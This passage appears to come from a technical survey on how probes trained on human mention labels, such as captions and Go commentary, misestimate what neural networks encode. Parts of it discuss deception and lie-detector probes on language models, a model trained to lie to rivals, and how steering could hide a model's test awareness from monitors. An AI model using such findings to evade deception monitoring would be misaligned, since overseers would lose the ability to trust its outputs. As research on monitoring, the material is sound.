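For the newer models, most of the signal is available from the caption's wording, so a high score from a hallucination probe is weak evidence that the probe compares the caption with the picture. The text-only probe also flagged 46–60% of non-assertive mentions, so using the caption alone did not enable it to reliably distinguish naming an object from claiming that it is present.

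### Adding non-assertive examples to the training data

Hsu and colleagues tried the direct remedy, adding the missing non-assertive mentions to the probes' training data as negatives, in increasing amounts. The table gives the range across five trained probes, with amounts relative to the number of hallucinated examples.

| Non-assertive examples added | Non-assertive mentions flagged, LLaVA-1.5 | Non-assertive mentions flagged, four newer models |
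|---|---|---|
| None | 18–52% | 48–80% |
| As many as occur naturally | 11–23% | 16–46% |
| 10% | 4–6% | 18–46% |
| 30% | 2–3% | 9–22% |
| All available (53–100% on the newer models) | 1–2% | 5–10% |

On LLaVA-1.5, adding twenty examples roughly halved the error and adding about a hundred nearly removed it, while the probes still detected almost as many real hallucinations as before. The newer models needed five to ten times as much data, and their probes became worse at detecting real hallucinations. With all the examples added, the detection rate fell by 10 percentage points or more in 15 of the 20 combinations of probe and newer model. For one probe on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it fell from 64% to 51%.

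The reason seems to be that the newer models word their hedges differently when the object is absent, and the probes pick up on the difference. Before the repair, a probe on the middle layer flagged 73–83% of these models' hedges when the object was absent and 43–47% when it was present. On LLaVA-1.5 the two rates were almost equal. The text-only probe showed the same pattern more weakly. Retraining then pushes a probe to ignore a cue that also marks real hallucinations. When every model read LLaVA-1.5's captions instead of its own, adding 10% was enough to bring the error down to 2–11% on the newer models, which suggests that the cause lies more in the captions than in the models' internal workings.

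The repair also transferred poorly between kinds of mention. When the researchers left hedges out of the added examples, the newer models' error on hedges rose from 18–24% to 44–58%. Leaving out depictions had a similar effect on depictions, while leaving out negations or purposes raised error on them by at most 9 points. A researcher who adds only negated captions will therefore fix little besides negation.

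An alternative is to filter the text before any detector scores the mentions. A separate classifier that used only the caption filtered out 62–69% of non-assertive mentions, but also discarded 2–4% of the newer models' real hallucinations.

Hedges may not belong with the others, since "possibly a bird" could count as a weak claim. Hsu and colleagues retrained the probes with every hedge treated as an assertion. Without added examples, the probes still flagged 29–58% of the remaining non-assertive mentions, so the main finding doesn't depend on how hedges are classified.

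*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows why such examples matter in a much simpler setting. A language model has a secret bit, 0 or 1, and must report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit always matches the answer the game calls for, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either. In conversations with rivals, the true bit is always the opposite of that answer. For a version of Gemma-2-9B trained to play the game, the ally-trained probe had an AUC of 0.006 for the true bit in rival conversations, which means it ranked nearly every pair of 0 and 1 examples in the wrong order. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, but it also had about twice as many examples, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the two labels. The ambiguity follows from the labels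 alone. If every training caption that names a dog belongs to a photograph with a dog in it, the labels can't determine whether a probe learns mention or presence.

### When the input is itself text

A language model's input includes the concept word, whereas an image classifier's input excludes the caption that supplied its label. A probe on a language model can therefore score well by detecting vocabulary. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) tested whether features that researchers had identified as signs of reasoning were responding to vocabulary. Sparse autoencoders are networks that learn, without labels, to break activations down into many separate features. The study inserted words typical of reasoning into text that contained no reasoning, and many of the features became active. It then paraphrased real reasoning to remove the typical words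 while keeping the meaning, and the features became inactive.

The problem is harder for deception probes, because a text can contain a false sentence without anybody trying to deceive. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two published probes for the language model Llama-3.3-70B. One was trained on data from instructions to state facts honestly or deceptively, and the other on scenes in which a character has a reason to lie. Gupta and colleagues then collected responses that they considered honest, many of which contained falsehoods, and counted how often each probe flagged them as deceptive.

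| Honest task | Flagged as deceptive |
|---|---|
| Sarcasm, a game of "wrong answers only", counterfactuals, reciting a liar's lines as an actor | 87–100% by both probes |
| Speaking as a medieval peasant | 96% by the probe trained on scenes, 4% by the probe trained on instructions |
| Speaking as an alien, paraphrasing a lie, translating a lie into Spanish | Below 36% by both probes |

The probes clearly don't isolate an intention to deceive. An actor who recites "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week" in rehearsal isn't deceiving anyone. It is less clear what the probes detect instead, but Gupta and colleagues suggest role-play, factual error or a general connection with deception.

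The low rates rule out the simplest explanation, that the probes react whenever deception comes up. The translation tasks included a lie and the liar's motives, and the prompt in the printed example contains the word "deception". But the rates don't prove understanding, because each score is an average over the whole response, and the printed translation ends with a harmless note about its own tone, which could dilute the signal. The alien in the printed example correctly names Russia as the largest country, so some of those responses may have contained no falsehood. The tests also cover only two probes on one model, and Gupta and colleagues warn against generalising to others.

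*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found similar errors in a general deception probe, which flagged many harmless requests for fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson. A probe trained more narrowly on outright lies classified that answer correctly. The study suggests that the general probe may flag a truthful answer as deceptive when the role would call for a lie.

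Whether the peasant's answer is a false alarm depends on the definition of lying. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, use the opposite convention. They had three language models answer questions as flat-earthers, medieval physicians and other characters with false beliefs, and they count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. They chose this definition because a user who reads a falsehood is exposed to it whatever role the model was playing. By that standard, a probe that flags a medieval peasant's false statement is correct.

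Many of the eight existing probes the researchers tested also failed under this definition, especially when true and false answers followed the same role-play instruction. They then built tests in which truth conflicted with something that usually accompanies it. In one, the model was told to add 7 and 6 and answer in square brackets, and the probe compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong answer in square brackets. Every probe failed at least one of these tests. Many tracked whether an answer obeyed the instruction, or how likely the model was to produce it, instead of whether it was true.

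### Concepts that are implied but not named

Removing the concept word is one way to stop a probe from relying on it. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, did this for the concepts ambition, investigation, democracy and envy.

The researchers started with 30,000 short passages from old books, which they used only as models of sentence structure. For each passage, GPT-4o wrote one new text that implied the concept and one unrelated to it. In one passage, a Miss Anstice says, "I want the girls to understand this." The positive example for ambition based on it has Jake announce that he aims to reach a million followers, and the negative example has Sarah post that she needs the followers to see something. The researchers dropped any pair in which either text contained the concept's name or a close synonym, which for ambition included words beginning with "ambit"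 or "aspir".

GPT-4o doesn't always follow such instructions, so the researchers had it label every text again with a written definition of the concept, and kept only the pairs whose two labels differed. They checked this second step against human labels.

| Concept | Texts in the dataset | Human-labelled texts used for the check | Agreement with the human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition | 11,854 | 360, from four annotators | 98% |
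| Envy | 15,350 | 471, from four annotators | 93% |
| Democracy | 10,270 | 600, from one annotator | 92% |
| Investigation | 8,296 | 500, from one annotator | 92% |

The four annotators agreed well, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two people) of 0.75 for both ambition and envy. The researchers then removed the texts the annotators had disagreed on most, so the 98% and 93% describe the clearer cases. For the other two concepts, nobody measured whether a second person would give the same labels.

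Probes trained on these texts reached about 90% accuracy for ambition in the middle and late layers of Llama-3-8B. Abdelwahab and colleagues also trained a probe on the average of the model's initial word vectors, before any layer had combined the words into a meaning, and it reached 87%. Even with the name removed, a probe can apparently get most of its accuracy from words such as "aim", "reach" and "million". The researchers point out that averaging fails in longer stories, where the score of a probe on the latest word rises during a sentence about ambition and falls afterwards. The activations therefore follow the recent text, but a detector of recent ambition-related words could behave in much the same way.

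Another gap in the dataset comes from the instructions for negative examples, which ruled out even the opposite of the concept. The negatives for ambition should therefore contain no characters who turn down a promotion because they don't want to advance. A probe that detects the topic of ambition, whether the text attributes ambition to a character or denies it, would pass every test in this collection.

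### When a mention is the right target

A language model has to represent ambition in some form to understand "she had no ambition," so a probe that detects ambition there has found a real representation. Denials are also informative, because people tend to write them when something violates an expectation. In more than half of the negations that van Miltenburg and colleagues examined, the writer was pointing out a noticeable absence. A reader can infer from "A woman at graduation without a cap on" that people normally wear caps at graduation. A caption about a man with no shirt on is also good evidence of a bare chest, which a vision network can detect.

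Researchers sometimes want to study the act of writing itself. Psychiatric staff sometimes quote their patients word for word, possibly more often when they sense danger. In *Clinician-recalled quoted speech in electronic health records and risk of suicide attempt*, Jayasinghe, Bittar and colleagues (2020) counted the quoted phrases in the records of 1,503 people who had been in hospital after a suicide attempt, to test whether quotations became more frequent as the attempt approached. This test doesn't depend on whether the quoted statements were true.

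Labeling mentions is appropriate when the conclusion is about the text or its writer, such as what a passage is about, which words a model is likely to produce next, or what a clinician thought worth recording. If someone will act on the result as a fact about the world, for example by reporting that a model has lied, a mention is not enough. Whether a depiction counts as a positive also depends on the use. A painting of a dog is a correct positive for a probe of dog-like shapes, but a false positive in a count of the animals in a room.

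Two sets of passages would show what a probe has learned to detect. Passages in the first set name the concept but state that it is absent, and passages in the second imply the concept without using related vocabulary. A mention probe should respond only to the first set, a presence probe only to the second, and a topic probe to both.

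## What a probe learns from mention labels

A reviewer's decision to mention an atari depends on whether there is one, but also on the rest of the position. For an input x, the rules of probability split the chance of a mention into two parts:

P(mentioned | x) = P(mentioned | present, x) × P(present | x) + P(mentioned | absent, x) × P(absent | x)

The first product is the chance of a correct mention, and the second is the chance of a false one. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) derived this identity for labels whose error rate varies from input to input. *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (Misra, Zitnick and colleagues, 2015) applied the same identity to image captions.

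A probe fitted to mention labels estimates the left side. Training usually minimises log loss. If a share q of the inputs with given activations contain a mention, and the probe outputs s for them, the average loss is −q log s − (1 − q) log(1 − s), which is lowest when s equals q. The best output is therefore the probability of a mention, even if the researcher has named the label "atari". A linear probe gets as close to that probability as a weighted sum of activations allows.

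How much this misleads a researcher depends on two rates in the identity: the mention rate, P(mentioned | present, x), and the spurious-mention rate, P(mentioned | absent, x). These rates may be constant across inputs, vary with the input, or depend on something outside the input.

### Case 1: mention depends only on presence

If the mention rate is a constant r and the spurious-mention rate a constant f, the identity simplifies to

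P(mentioned | x) = f + (r − f) × P(present | x)

As long as r is larger than f, the ideal output rises linearly with the probability of presence, so the inputs keep their order and only the scale changes. If reviewers mention a quarter of all ataris (r = 0.25) and never name one that isn't there (f = 0), the ideal output for a certain atari is 0.25, so a probe with the usual cut-off of 0.5 would flag nothing.

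The AUC shrinks as well. Let b be the share of mentioned inputs that have the concept, a the share of unmentioned inputs that have it, and A the probe's true AUC, measured against presence. The observed AUC is the probability that a random mentioned input scores above a random unmentioned one. These pairs are of four kinds, depending on whether each input has the concept.

| Mentioned input | Unmentioned input | Share of pairs | Chance that the mentioned input scores higher |
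|---|---|---|---|
| Concept present | Concept absent | b(1 − a) | A |
| Concept absent | Concept present | (1 − b)a | 1 − A |
| Concept present | Concept present | ba | 0.5 |
| Concept absent | Concept absent | (1 − b)(1 − a) | 0.5 |

The last two rows are 0.5 because, in this case, a mention carries no information about an input beyond presence. Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

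observed AUC − 0.5 = (b − a) × (true AUC − 0.5)

In *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Jain, White and Radivojac (2017) proved the same formula and inverted it to estimate the true AUC.

Scaled up tenfold, the earlier example of held-out Go positions has 10,000 positions, 4,000 with an atari and 1,000 with a mention, all of them correct. Here b is 1 and a is 3,000/9,000, or one third, so every probe's measured AUC is two thirds as far from 0.5 as its true AUC. This is why the perfect detector scores 0.833, and a probe with a true AUC of 0.8 scores 0.7.

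Omissions do the most harm when a concept is common. If reviewers mentioned almost none of the 4,000 ataris, a would approach 0.4 and a perfect detector would still score 0.8. For a concept present in 1% of inputs, omissions alone can't bring a perfect detector's score below 0.995. Spurious mentions can do more harm than omissions when a concept is rare. If half the mentions of a concept present in 1% of inputs are spurious, a perfect detector scores only about 0.75.

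Since the factor b − a is the same for every probe, the better probe still gets the higher AUC. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) proved in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* that this holds for any scoring function. They also showed that few other measures share the property. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on positives and on negatives, is one of the few. In the example, the perfect detector has a balanced accuracy of 83% and a probe that always answers "absent" has 50%, even though the second probe has the higher plain accuracy.

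### Case 2: mention also depends on the input

People don't choose at random which cases to mention. When Misra and colleagues let the mention rate vary with the image, their model's average precision at predicting the words in COCO's captions rose from 34.3 to 36.3 out of 100.

Suppose that players are fighting over the stones in 1,000 of the 4,000 ataris, and that these contested ataris receive 800 of the 1,000 mentions. The 3,000 quiet ataris receive the other 200. The table compares three possible detectors.

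| Detector | AUC on mention labels | AUC on presence labels |
|---|---|---|
| Fires on every atari | 0.833 | 1.000 |
| Fires only on contested ataris | 0.889 | 0.625 |
| Ranks contested ataris first, then quiet ones, then all other positions | 0.956 | 1.000 |

The mention labels wrongly rank the contested-only detector above the detector that fires on every atari. In two thirds of the pairs used to compute the mention score, the unmentioned position has no atari. The every-atari detector gets all of these right, and the contested-only detector scores 0.9 on them. In the remaining third, both positions have an atari. The every-atari detector scores at chance on these, while the contested-only detector scores 0.87, because 80% of the mentioned ataris are contested and only 7% of the unmentioned ones are. This advantage outweighs its losses on the other pairs and brings its overall score to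 0.889. No detector could score that high if mention depended only on presence, so such a score would be a sign that Case 1 doesn't apply.

The detector in the last row is the best possible predictor of mentions, and it still ranks every atari above every other position. Training on mention labels therefore rewards a probe for encoding salience, but doesn't have to make it worse at detecting presence. Spurious mentions can make it worse, however. Reviewers mention only 6.7% of the quiet ataris, so if they name a hypothetical atari in 10% of the fights that contain none, even the best predictor of mentions will rank those fights above the quiet ataris. The probe's limited capacity can also make it worse. If a layer represents contested fights clearly and quiet ataris faintly, a linear probe trained on a modest number of comments may learn to detect only the fights. Menon and colleagues warned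 in 2016 that results for the best of all scoring functions need not hold for linear ones.

The same paper gives conditions under which the ranking is preserved even though errors depend on the input. Roughly, errors must be most common where presence is most doubtful, and the omission rate minus the spurious-mention rate must not rise as presence becomes more certain. The errors of an annotator who struggles with borderline cases can meet these conditions. In a simulation with handwritten 6s and 7s, the researchers flipped 30% of the labels, mostly for digits near the boundary between the two classes. An ordinary linear model trained on these labels still classified 94.5% of new digits correctly.

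Human commentary often breaks these conditions because people leave out what is obvious. In one of the paper's counterexamples, the chance of a wrong label is half the probability that the concept is present. An input that has the concept with probability 0.75 receives a positive label 56% of the time, while an input that certainly has it receives one only 50% of the time. A probe that predicted these labels perfectly would rank the input that might have the concept above the one that certainly does.

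### Case 3: mention depends on something outside the input

Writers may also use information that the network never receives. A Go reviewer can look ahead to see which stones died, and a radiologist can compare a scan with last year's.

Suppose reviewers mention an atari 60% of the time if the opponent later captures the stone, and 10% of the time otherwise. If a capture follows in 30% of cases and nothing in the position helps predict it, the mention rate is 25% for every atari. The outside information only adds noise, so the formula from Case 1 applies.

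The position usually gives some indication of whether the capture will happen. Where a capture is 80% likely, the mention rate is 50%, and where it is 5% likely, the rate is 12.5%. A probe can then raise its score by predicting the capture, as in Case 2. A researcher might conclude that the network represents atari especially well, when the score comes partly from the network's estimate of who will win the fight.

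Outside information causes a further problem when two networks receive different inputs, because only one may receive the information the writer had. In the Go study, only the network trained by reinforcement learning receives recent moves. Tomlin and colleagues found that the word "ko", a sequence of repeated captures, was easier to predict from that network (AUC 0.86) than from the one trained to imitate recorded games (0.80). They suggest that the difference in inputs may be responsible. But the gap for "eye" was just as large (0.73 against 0.67), and eyes are visible in the current position. The history may help more generally, because comments on a move are probably often about the stone just played, and only the network with the history receives information about which stone that was.

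Instructions can keep some hindsight out of the text. In *Apprentice* (2026), a language model explains moves a player has already made in a visual game, using the screens from before and after each move. The model is instructed to phrase the expected outcome as a prediction and to leave out anything that only the later screen reveals. This should keep later facts out of the annotations, but hindsight may still affect what the model chooses to mention, since it can focus more on whatever turned out to matter.

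### Whether the network encodes the concept

If mention depends only on presence, an observed AUC above 0.5 is conservative evidence that the activations carry information about the concept. The true AUC is higher than the observed one if the mention labels contain any errors.

This guarantee no longer holds once salience affects mentions. Suppose that a quarter of the 6,000 positions without an atari are also fights. A detector that fires on every fight then fires on a quarter of the positions with an atari and a quarter of those without. It carries no information about atari, so its AUC on presence labels is exactly 0.5, but its AUC on mention labels is 0.81. This example is calculated from assumed numbers, but it shows that no AUC below 1 on mention labels is enough by itself to establish that a network encodes the concept.

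A low score is also poor evidence that the concept is missing. The Go study provides an indirect check. The input to its imitation network sorts stones into six grids by colour and number of liberties (the empty points next to a stone's group). One grid for each colour almost certainly marks the stones with a single liberty. If so, a linear probe on the raw input could detect every atari by adding those two grids. Yet the best probe for the word "atari", on any layer including the input, had an AUC of only 0.69. Since the information would then have been available, the low score must come from the labels or the probe's training. If training worked well and mention depended only on presence, b − a could be at most 0.38.

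Misra and colleagues directly measured how much worse image classifiers perform when trained on mention labels. They trained one classifier on caption words and another on COCO's object annotations, then scored both against the annotations for 73 kinds of object. The mention-trained classifier reached an average precision of 63.7, compared with 76.3 for the one trained on presence. It had clearly learned a good deal about presence, but less than it could have learned from the images. The researchers trained whole image networks instead of probes on a fixed network, so the result shows how much mention labels lower performance, not how often a researcher would draw the wrong conclusion about what a network encodes.

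### Which layer and which network

When mention depends only on presence, b and a are properties of the labels and are the same for every layer, so the best layer stays the best. But the differences between layers shrink. If they shrink to two thirds of their size, it takes roughly 2.25 times as many examples to tell two layers apart with the same confidence. The same is true of two networks tested on the same positions and comments.

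Comparisons between concepts are less safe, because each concept has its own b and a. A network might encode one concept with a true AUC of 0.95 and another with 0.85. If the factor is two thirds for the first and 0.95 for the second, the observed scores are 0.80 and 0.83, so the second concept appears to be the better encoded one. Comparing two networks has the same problem if each has its own set of comments.

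The example of contested ataris quantifies the earlier point that salience can make a later layer look best. A probe on an early layer that represents only the presence of atari can reach 0.833, while one on a later layer that also represents whether the stones are contested can reach 0.956. A probe could reach 0.889 even on a layer that had completely lost the quiet ataris. This effect is derived and has not yet been measured. Tomlin and colleagues found that the layers that best predicted keyword labels came later than those that best predicted rule-based labels, but the two kinds of label covered largely different concepts.

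Mention scores can mislead the choice between two networks for the same reason, since the network that better represents the ataris people consider important tends to score higher. In the Go study, the reinforcement-learning network scored 0.73 for "atari" and the imitation network 0.69, although only the imitation network receives liberties as input. The stronger reinforcement-learning network may better distinguish the ataris that matter, or it may benefit from seeing the recent moves. The mention scores can't distinguish between these explanations, and neither implies that the network detects atari better.

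### Steering with the learned direction

Researchers also use directions to steer a model. They add a vector to the model's activations as it runs to strengthen a behaviour, or subtract the vector to weaken the behaviour. The simplest steering vector is the average activation on the positive examples minus the average on the negative examples.

In Case 1, the mentioned examples are a mixture with a share b of present cases, and the unmentioned examples are a mixture with a share a. Subtracting one average from the other gives

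mention vector = (b − a) × presence vector

The vector points in the right direction but is too short by the same factor that shrinks the AUC. A researcher who tunes the steering strength will correct the length without knowing it.

In Case 2, the vector's direction also changes. Let d be the average change in activations from a position without an atari to one with a quiet atari, and e the further change from a quiet atari to a contested one. In the example, presence labels give a vector of d + 0.25e, while mention labels give 0.67d + 0.78e, so the weight on e relative to d is more than four times as large with mention labels. Steering with the mention-label vector would push the network towards fights at least as much as towards atari.

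The closest measurements come from deliberately corrupted data. In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors for six behaviours, such as power-seeking, in three language models. They used 800 pairs of responses for each behaviour, with only one response in each pair showing it. When they swapped the two responses in some of the pairs, the vector became much shorter but its direction barely changed. The formula predicts this, since swapping a fraction q of the pairs should leave 1 − 2q of the length. Steering became noticeably weaker for most behaviours once they swapped more than 20% of the pairs, partly because they kept the steering strength fixed.

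In one experiment, replacing some pairs with examples of a different behaviour turned the vector towards that behaviour, and steering with the vector tended to induce the unwanted behaviour too. Salience in mention labels should have a similar effect, though the experiment didn't use labels from human text. For example, if the labels for test awareness come from reasoning that voices it, the vector may combine recognising a test with a tendency to say so. Subtracting the vector could make a model stop mentioning tests while it still recognises them.

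*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a comparable mixture. It contrasts a model's successes and failures on items where one sentence contradicts another. The model answered "contradiction" in nearly every success and "entailment" (that one sentence follows from the other) in nearly every failure. A vector built from this contrast should therefore capture a preference for one answer over the other, whether or not it captures any understanding of contradiction.

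A probe's weights can be a poor steering vector even when the labels are correct. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) inserted artificial features into images, such as a timestamp on a photograph of skin, to compare a network's activations for the same image with and without the feature. Across all 13 convolutional layers of an image network, the difference between the average activations with and without the feature matched the true change better than a linear classifier's weights did. The classifier separated the two groups better, partly because its weights cancelled unrelated variation. Using the difference between averages removes that problem but doesn't correct mention labels, because the difference still includes the contested component e.

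With few examples, the labels determine even less of the direction. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained each of their photograph probes on 50 positives and 50 negatives, and the probes classified every training image correctly for all 148 concepts. Many directions can separate so few points in a space with so many dimensions, and different training algorithms produced different ones.

Steering may also do nothing, because a probe can read information that the network holds but doesn't use. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced which internal components of a language model contribute to a probe's score and which contribute to the model's output. Disabling the components that contributed only to the probe's score made that score collapse but hardly changed what the model wrote. The probe was almost unaffected by disabling the components that contributed only to the output, though this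 changed the model's answer every time.

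## Game commentary in Go and chess

A program can reconstruct every position in a recorded Go or chess game exactly. If a concept has a clear rule, the program can check whether it is present on the board and compare the answer with what a commentator wrote at that moment. Researchers can therefore count omissions and spurious mentions directly. The clearest counts come from simulated football and shogi (Japanese chess), and they indicate what to expect from comments on Go.

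### How often commentators mention an event

RoboCup, a robot football competition, has a simulated league whose software logs each match. For *Training a Multilingual Sportscaster*, Chen, Kim and Mooney (2014) had people type commentary while watching four finals. A rule-based program extracted 10,657 events from the logs, and the researchers matched each comment by hand to the event it described. The table gives the five most frequent events and how often the English commentary mentioned them.

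| Event | Occurrences | Share mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Ball stopped | 5,817 | 0.02% |
| Kick | 2,122 | 3.3% |
| Pass | 1,069 | 99.9% |
| Turnover | 566 | 21.4% |
| Bad pass | 371 | 42.9% |

A mention label for "pass" would be nearly perfect here, while one for "ball stopped" would find only one of 5,817 cases. The matching method exaggerates some of the differences because it counts each comment towards one event at most. A comment about a pass doesn't count as mentioning the kick that made it. Liang, Jordan and Klein (2009), in *Learning Semantic Correspondences with Less Supervision*, give an example from the same data: "pink11 makes a bad pass and was picked off by purple3." This comment describes both a bad pass and a turnover, but it can count towards only one of them.

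The rates are hard to recover without matching comments to events by hand. Chen's group wrote an algorithm that estimates them from the events in the five seconds before each comment. Its estimate for passes, 98%, was close, but its estimates of 91% for turnovers and 97% for bad passes were not. Timing shows that a comment came soon after a turnover, but not that the comment was about it.

Written match reports are more selective. Liang and colleagues used newspaper-style recaps of 78 American football games, each paired with a database of about 329 records. On average, annotators found only 24 links between a recap and its records. The recaps mentioned 70% of the scoring records and 1% of the records of punts (kicks that give the ball to the other team).

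Computed labels can also miss events, so a disagreement between a comment and a label is not always the commentator's error. Of the 2,036 English RoboCup comments, 1,539 described an event that the program had recorded in the previous five seconds. Some of the others were general remarks, such as "Purple team is very sloppy today". But in one case from the Korean commentary, the commentator correctly reported a pass that the program had missed because the referee called a free kick during the pass.

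### Comments about earlier and later positions

Shogi commentators often discuss positions other than the one on the board. In *Annotating Event Appearance for Japanese Chess Commentary Corpus*, Kameko and Mori (2020) identified 219 mentions of strategies, castles (defensive formations around the king) and named moves in commentary on nine professional games. Four strong amateurs judged where each strategy, castle or move appeared in the game.

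| Where the named thing appears | Mentions out of 219 (range across the four annotators) |
|---|---|
| In the current position | 91–100 |
| Only in an earlier position | 68–91 |
| In a possible later position | 10–15 |
| In none of these | 21–41 |

The annotators agreed well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.74. By their judgement, a keyword search that treated every mention as a sign of presence would be wrong more than half the time.

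Many of these errors differ from the non-assertive mentions in captions. A commentator who writes that a pawn sacrifice on move 85 still affects the game is making a true assertion about an earlier move. Matsuyoshi, Kameko and colleagues (2018), in *Annotating Modality Expressions and Event Factuality for a Japanese Chess Commentary Corpus*, had already classified the events mentioned in commentary on nine games by how the writer presented them. The commentary mentions 3,960 events, excluding words with a purely grammatical role and parts of names.

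| How the commentator presents the event | Events | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly true | 2,646 | 67% |
| Imagined, for example after "if" | 707 | 18% |
| Probably or possibly true or false | 306 | 8% |
| Certainly false | 140 | 4% |
| Question, wish, permission or comparison | 161 | 4% |

One person did all the labelling, so there is no measure of agreement between annotators. The commentators don't assert a third of the events, and these would produce many false positives. Filtering them out wouldn't be enough, because the "certainly true" row includes past events. An extractor for game commentary has to establish which position a statement is about as well as whether the writer asserts it.

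Kameko and Mori also tested what a classifier learns from such labels. They trained linear classifiers to predict from the pieces on the board which terms a comment would contain. For the 219 mentions, the classifiers' scores barely separated things in the current position from the rest, with an AUC of 0.50–0.61 depending on the annotator. The test is weak because it pooled scores for different terms, some of which are more common in comments, and used the raw board instead of a trained network's activations. Still, the results give no sign that training on mentions taught the classifiers much about presence.

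### Probing two Go networks

The comments in the Go study came from the Go Teaching Ladder, a website where volunteers reviewed the games of weaker players. Tomlin and colleagues used 9,524 games on the full-size board, with 458,182 comments, or about 48 per game. They took 30 Go terms from an online glossary, choosing those that occurred most often in the comments. The most common terms each appeared in more than 15,000 comments, only about 3% of the total. They also added 60 control words. Half were the most frequent words in the comments, such as "the" and "white", and half had frequencies similar to those of the Go terms.

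They studied two networks. One learned to imitate the moves in 228,000 recorded games and played at the level of a good amateur. The other, the open-source program ELF OpenGo, learned by reinforcement, much as AlphaGo Zero did. For each network, they trained a separate linear probe for every label on every layer, including the raw input. They used ten-fold cross-validation, training on nine tenths of the data and testing on the remaining tenth, until each tenth had been the test set. A label's score is its average AUC on the layer where that average is highest.

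| Labels | Imitation network | Reinforcement-learning network |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based, average of four concepts | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Keywords, average of 30 terms | 0.68 | 0.70 |

The keywords were easier to predict than the control words (p = 1.8 × 10⁻⁵), and easier to predict from the trained imitation network than from a random network of the same design. The activations therefore contain information that helps predict which Go terms a reviewer will use, and some of that information comes from training.

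The two networks' scores had a correlation of 0.97 even though the networks differ in design, training and strength, so a word's score depended much more on the word than on the network. Both networks may have learned the same concepts about equally well, but the result would be the same if the labels limited how high each word could score.

Tomlin and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the two rows to noise in natural language. They warn that comments often mention things that didn't happen in the game, and that reviewers tend to leave out atari and eyes "because the annotator and players already know they exist". These omissions are systematic and make the labels least reliable where the concept is most obvious.

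### Wall, eye, cut and ladder

The two averages cover different concepts, which could explain part of the gap. Only three concepts have both kinds of label. The fourth rule-based concept is the ladder, a chase in which one player keeps threatening a group that can escape by only one point at a time. It has no keyword label because "ladder" was not among the 30 keywords.

| Concept | What the rule looks for | Keyword AUC, imitation | Keyword AUC, reinforcement |
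|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | Four or more stones of one colour in an unbroken row or column | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Eye | An empty area enclosed by one colour, with no enemy stones inside | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Cut | A move that stops the opponent from joining two groups next turn and leaves at least two liberties | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Ladder | A move on a group's last liberty that gives it exactly two liberties | None | None |

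For wall, eye and cut, the keyword scores average 0.67 and 0.71. The paper shows the rule-based scores for individual concepts only in a graph. But ladders scored by far the lowest of the four, so the other three must average more than 0.96 and 0.98. The gap between keyword and rule-based scores is therefore about as large for these three concepts as for the full sets.

Reviewers may omit things, but their comments may also disagree with the rules because the same word has a different meaning in each. The rule for a cut finds moves that a player could still make, whereas a reviewer may be discussing a cut that a player has just made. The rule for a wall is four stones in a row, which probably occurs on most boards after the opening, but reviewers usually use "wall" to mean a solid line that faces open space. The rule and the comments would therefore disagree even if reviewers mentioned every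 wall they saw.

Tomlin and colleagues had both kinds of label for the same positions but didn't report how often the labels agreed. Counting the comments that contain "eye", separately for positions with and without an eye, would give the mention rate and the spurious-mention rate under their rule. The same counts would give b − a in the AUC formula for mentions that depend only on presence, so a researcher could check whether that formula accounts for the keyword score.

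The ladder result shows the advantage of a computed label. Go programs are known to play ladders badly, and the researchers noticed that their imitation network often did. Ladders were also harder to predict from that network than from the stronger one. The same rule produced the labels for both networks, so reviewers' habits can't explain the difference, though they could explain a low score for the word "atari".

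### Why keywords peak in later layers

Rule-based concepts were easiest to predict from early layers of both networks, and keywords from later ones. Tomlin and colleagues infer that reviewers write about high-level abstractions and that the later layers encode similar abstractions. This explanation is plausible for "sente" (roughly, the initiative) or "influence", which nobody can find by matching a simple pattern of stones. It fits "wall", "eye" and "atari" less well, because they describe fairly simple arrangements.

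Salience could explain the late peaks, as in the example of the contested ataris. Later layers may encode which moves matter, and reviewers write about those moves because players improve by learning about their mistakes and the urgent points. One volunteer quoted on the Go Teaching Ladder's *What others say about us* page found that the players' "concerns and questions point me in directions that I would not otherwise notice".

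Evidence from chess supports the first half of this explanation. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied Leela Chess Zero, a strong open-source chess program, by feeding each layer's activations directly into the part of the network that selects a move. In a tournament between the resulting players, the rating rose only from 993 at layer 5 to 1,117 at layer 11, then jumped to 2,268 at the full network's output. Each layer's ranking of possible moves was almost uncorrelated with the final ranking until the last few layers.

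The Leela findings don't show that the Go networks work the same way. Leela is a transformer, unlike the networks in the Go study, and the method measures what the final move-selecting part can use, which may be less than a probe could find. In the reinforcement-learning Go network, keyword scores also decline in the final layers, where the choice of move should be clearest. If relevance to the next move fully explained the scores, they should have stayed high through those layers.

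Distance on the board could also produce late peaks. Each step in the convolutional networks these Go programs use combines information from neighbouring points, so a relation between distant stones takes several layers to compute. McGrath and colleagues point out that, for this reason, the capture of a queen from across the board can be read only in later layers of AlphaZero. A ladder or a large sphere of influence may need late layers for the same reason, without being more abstract or more relevant than an eye in the corner.

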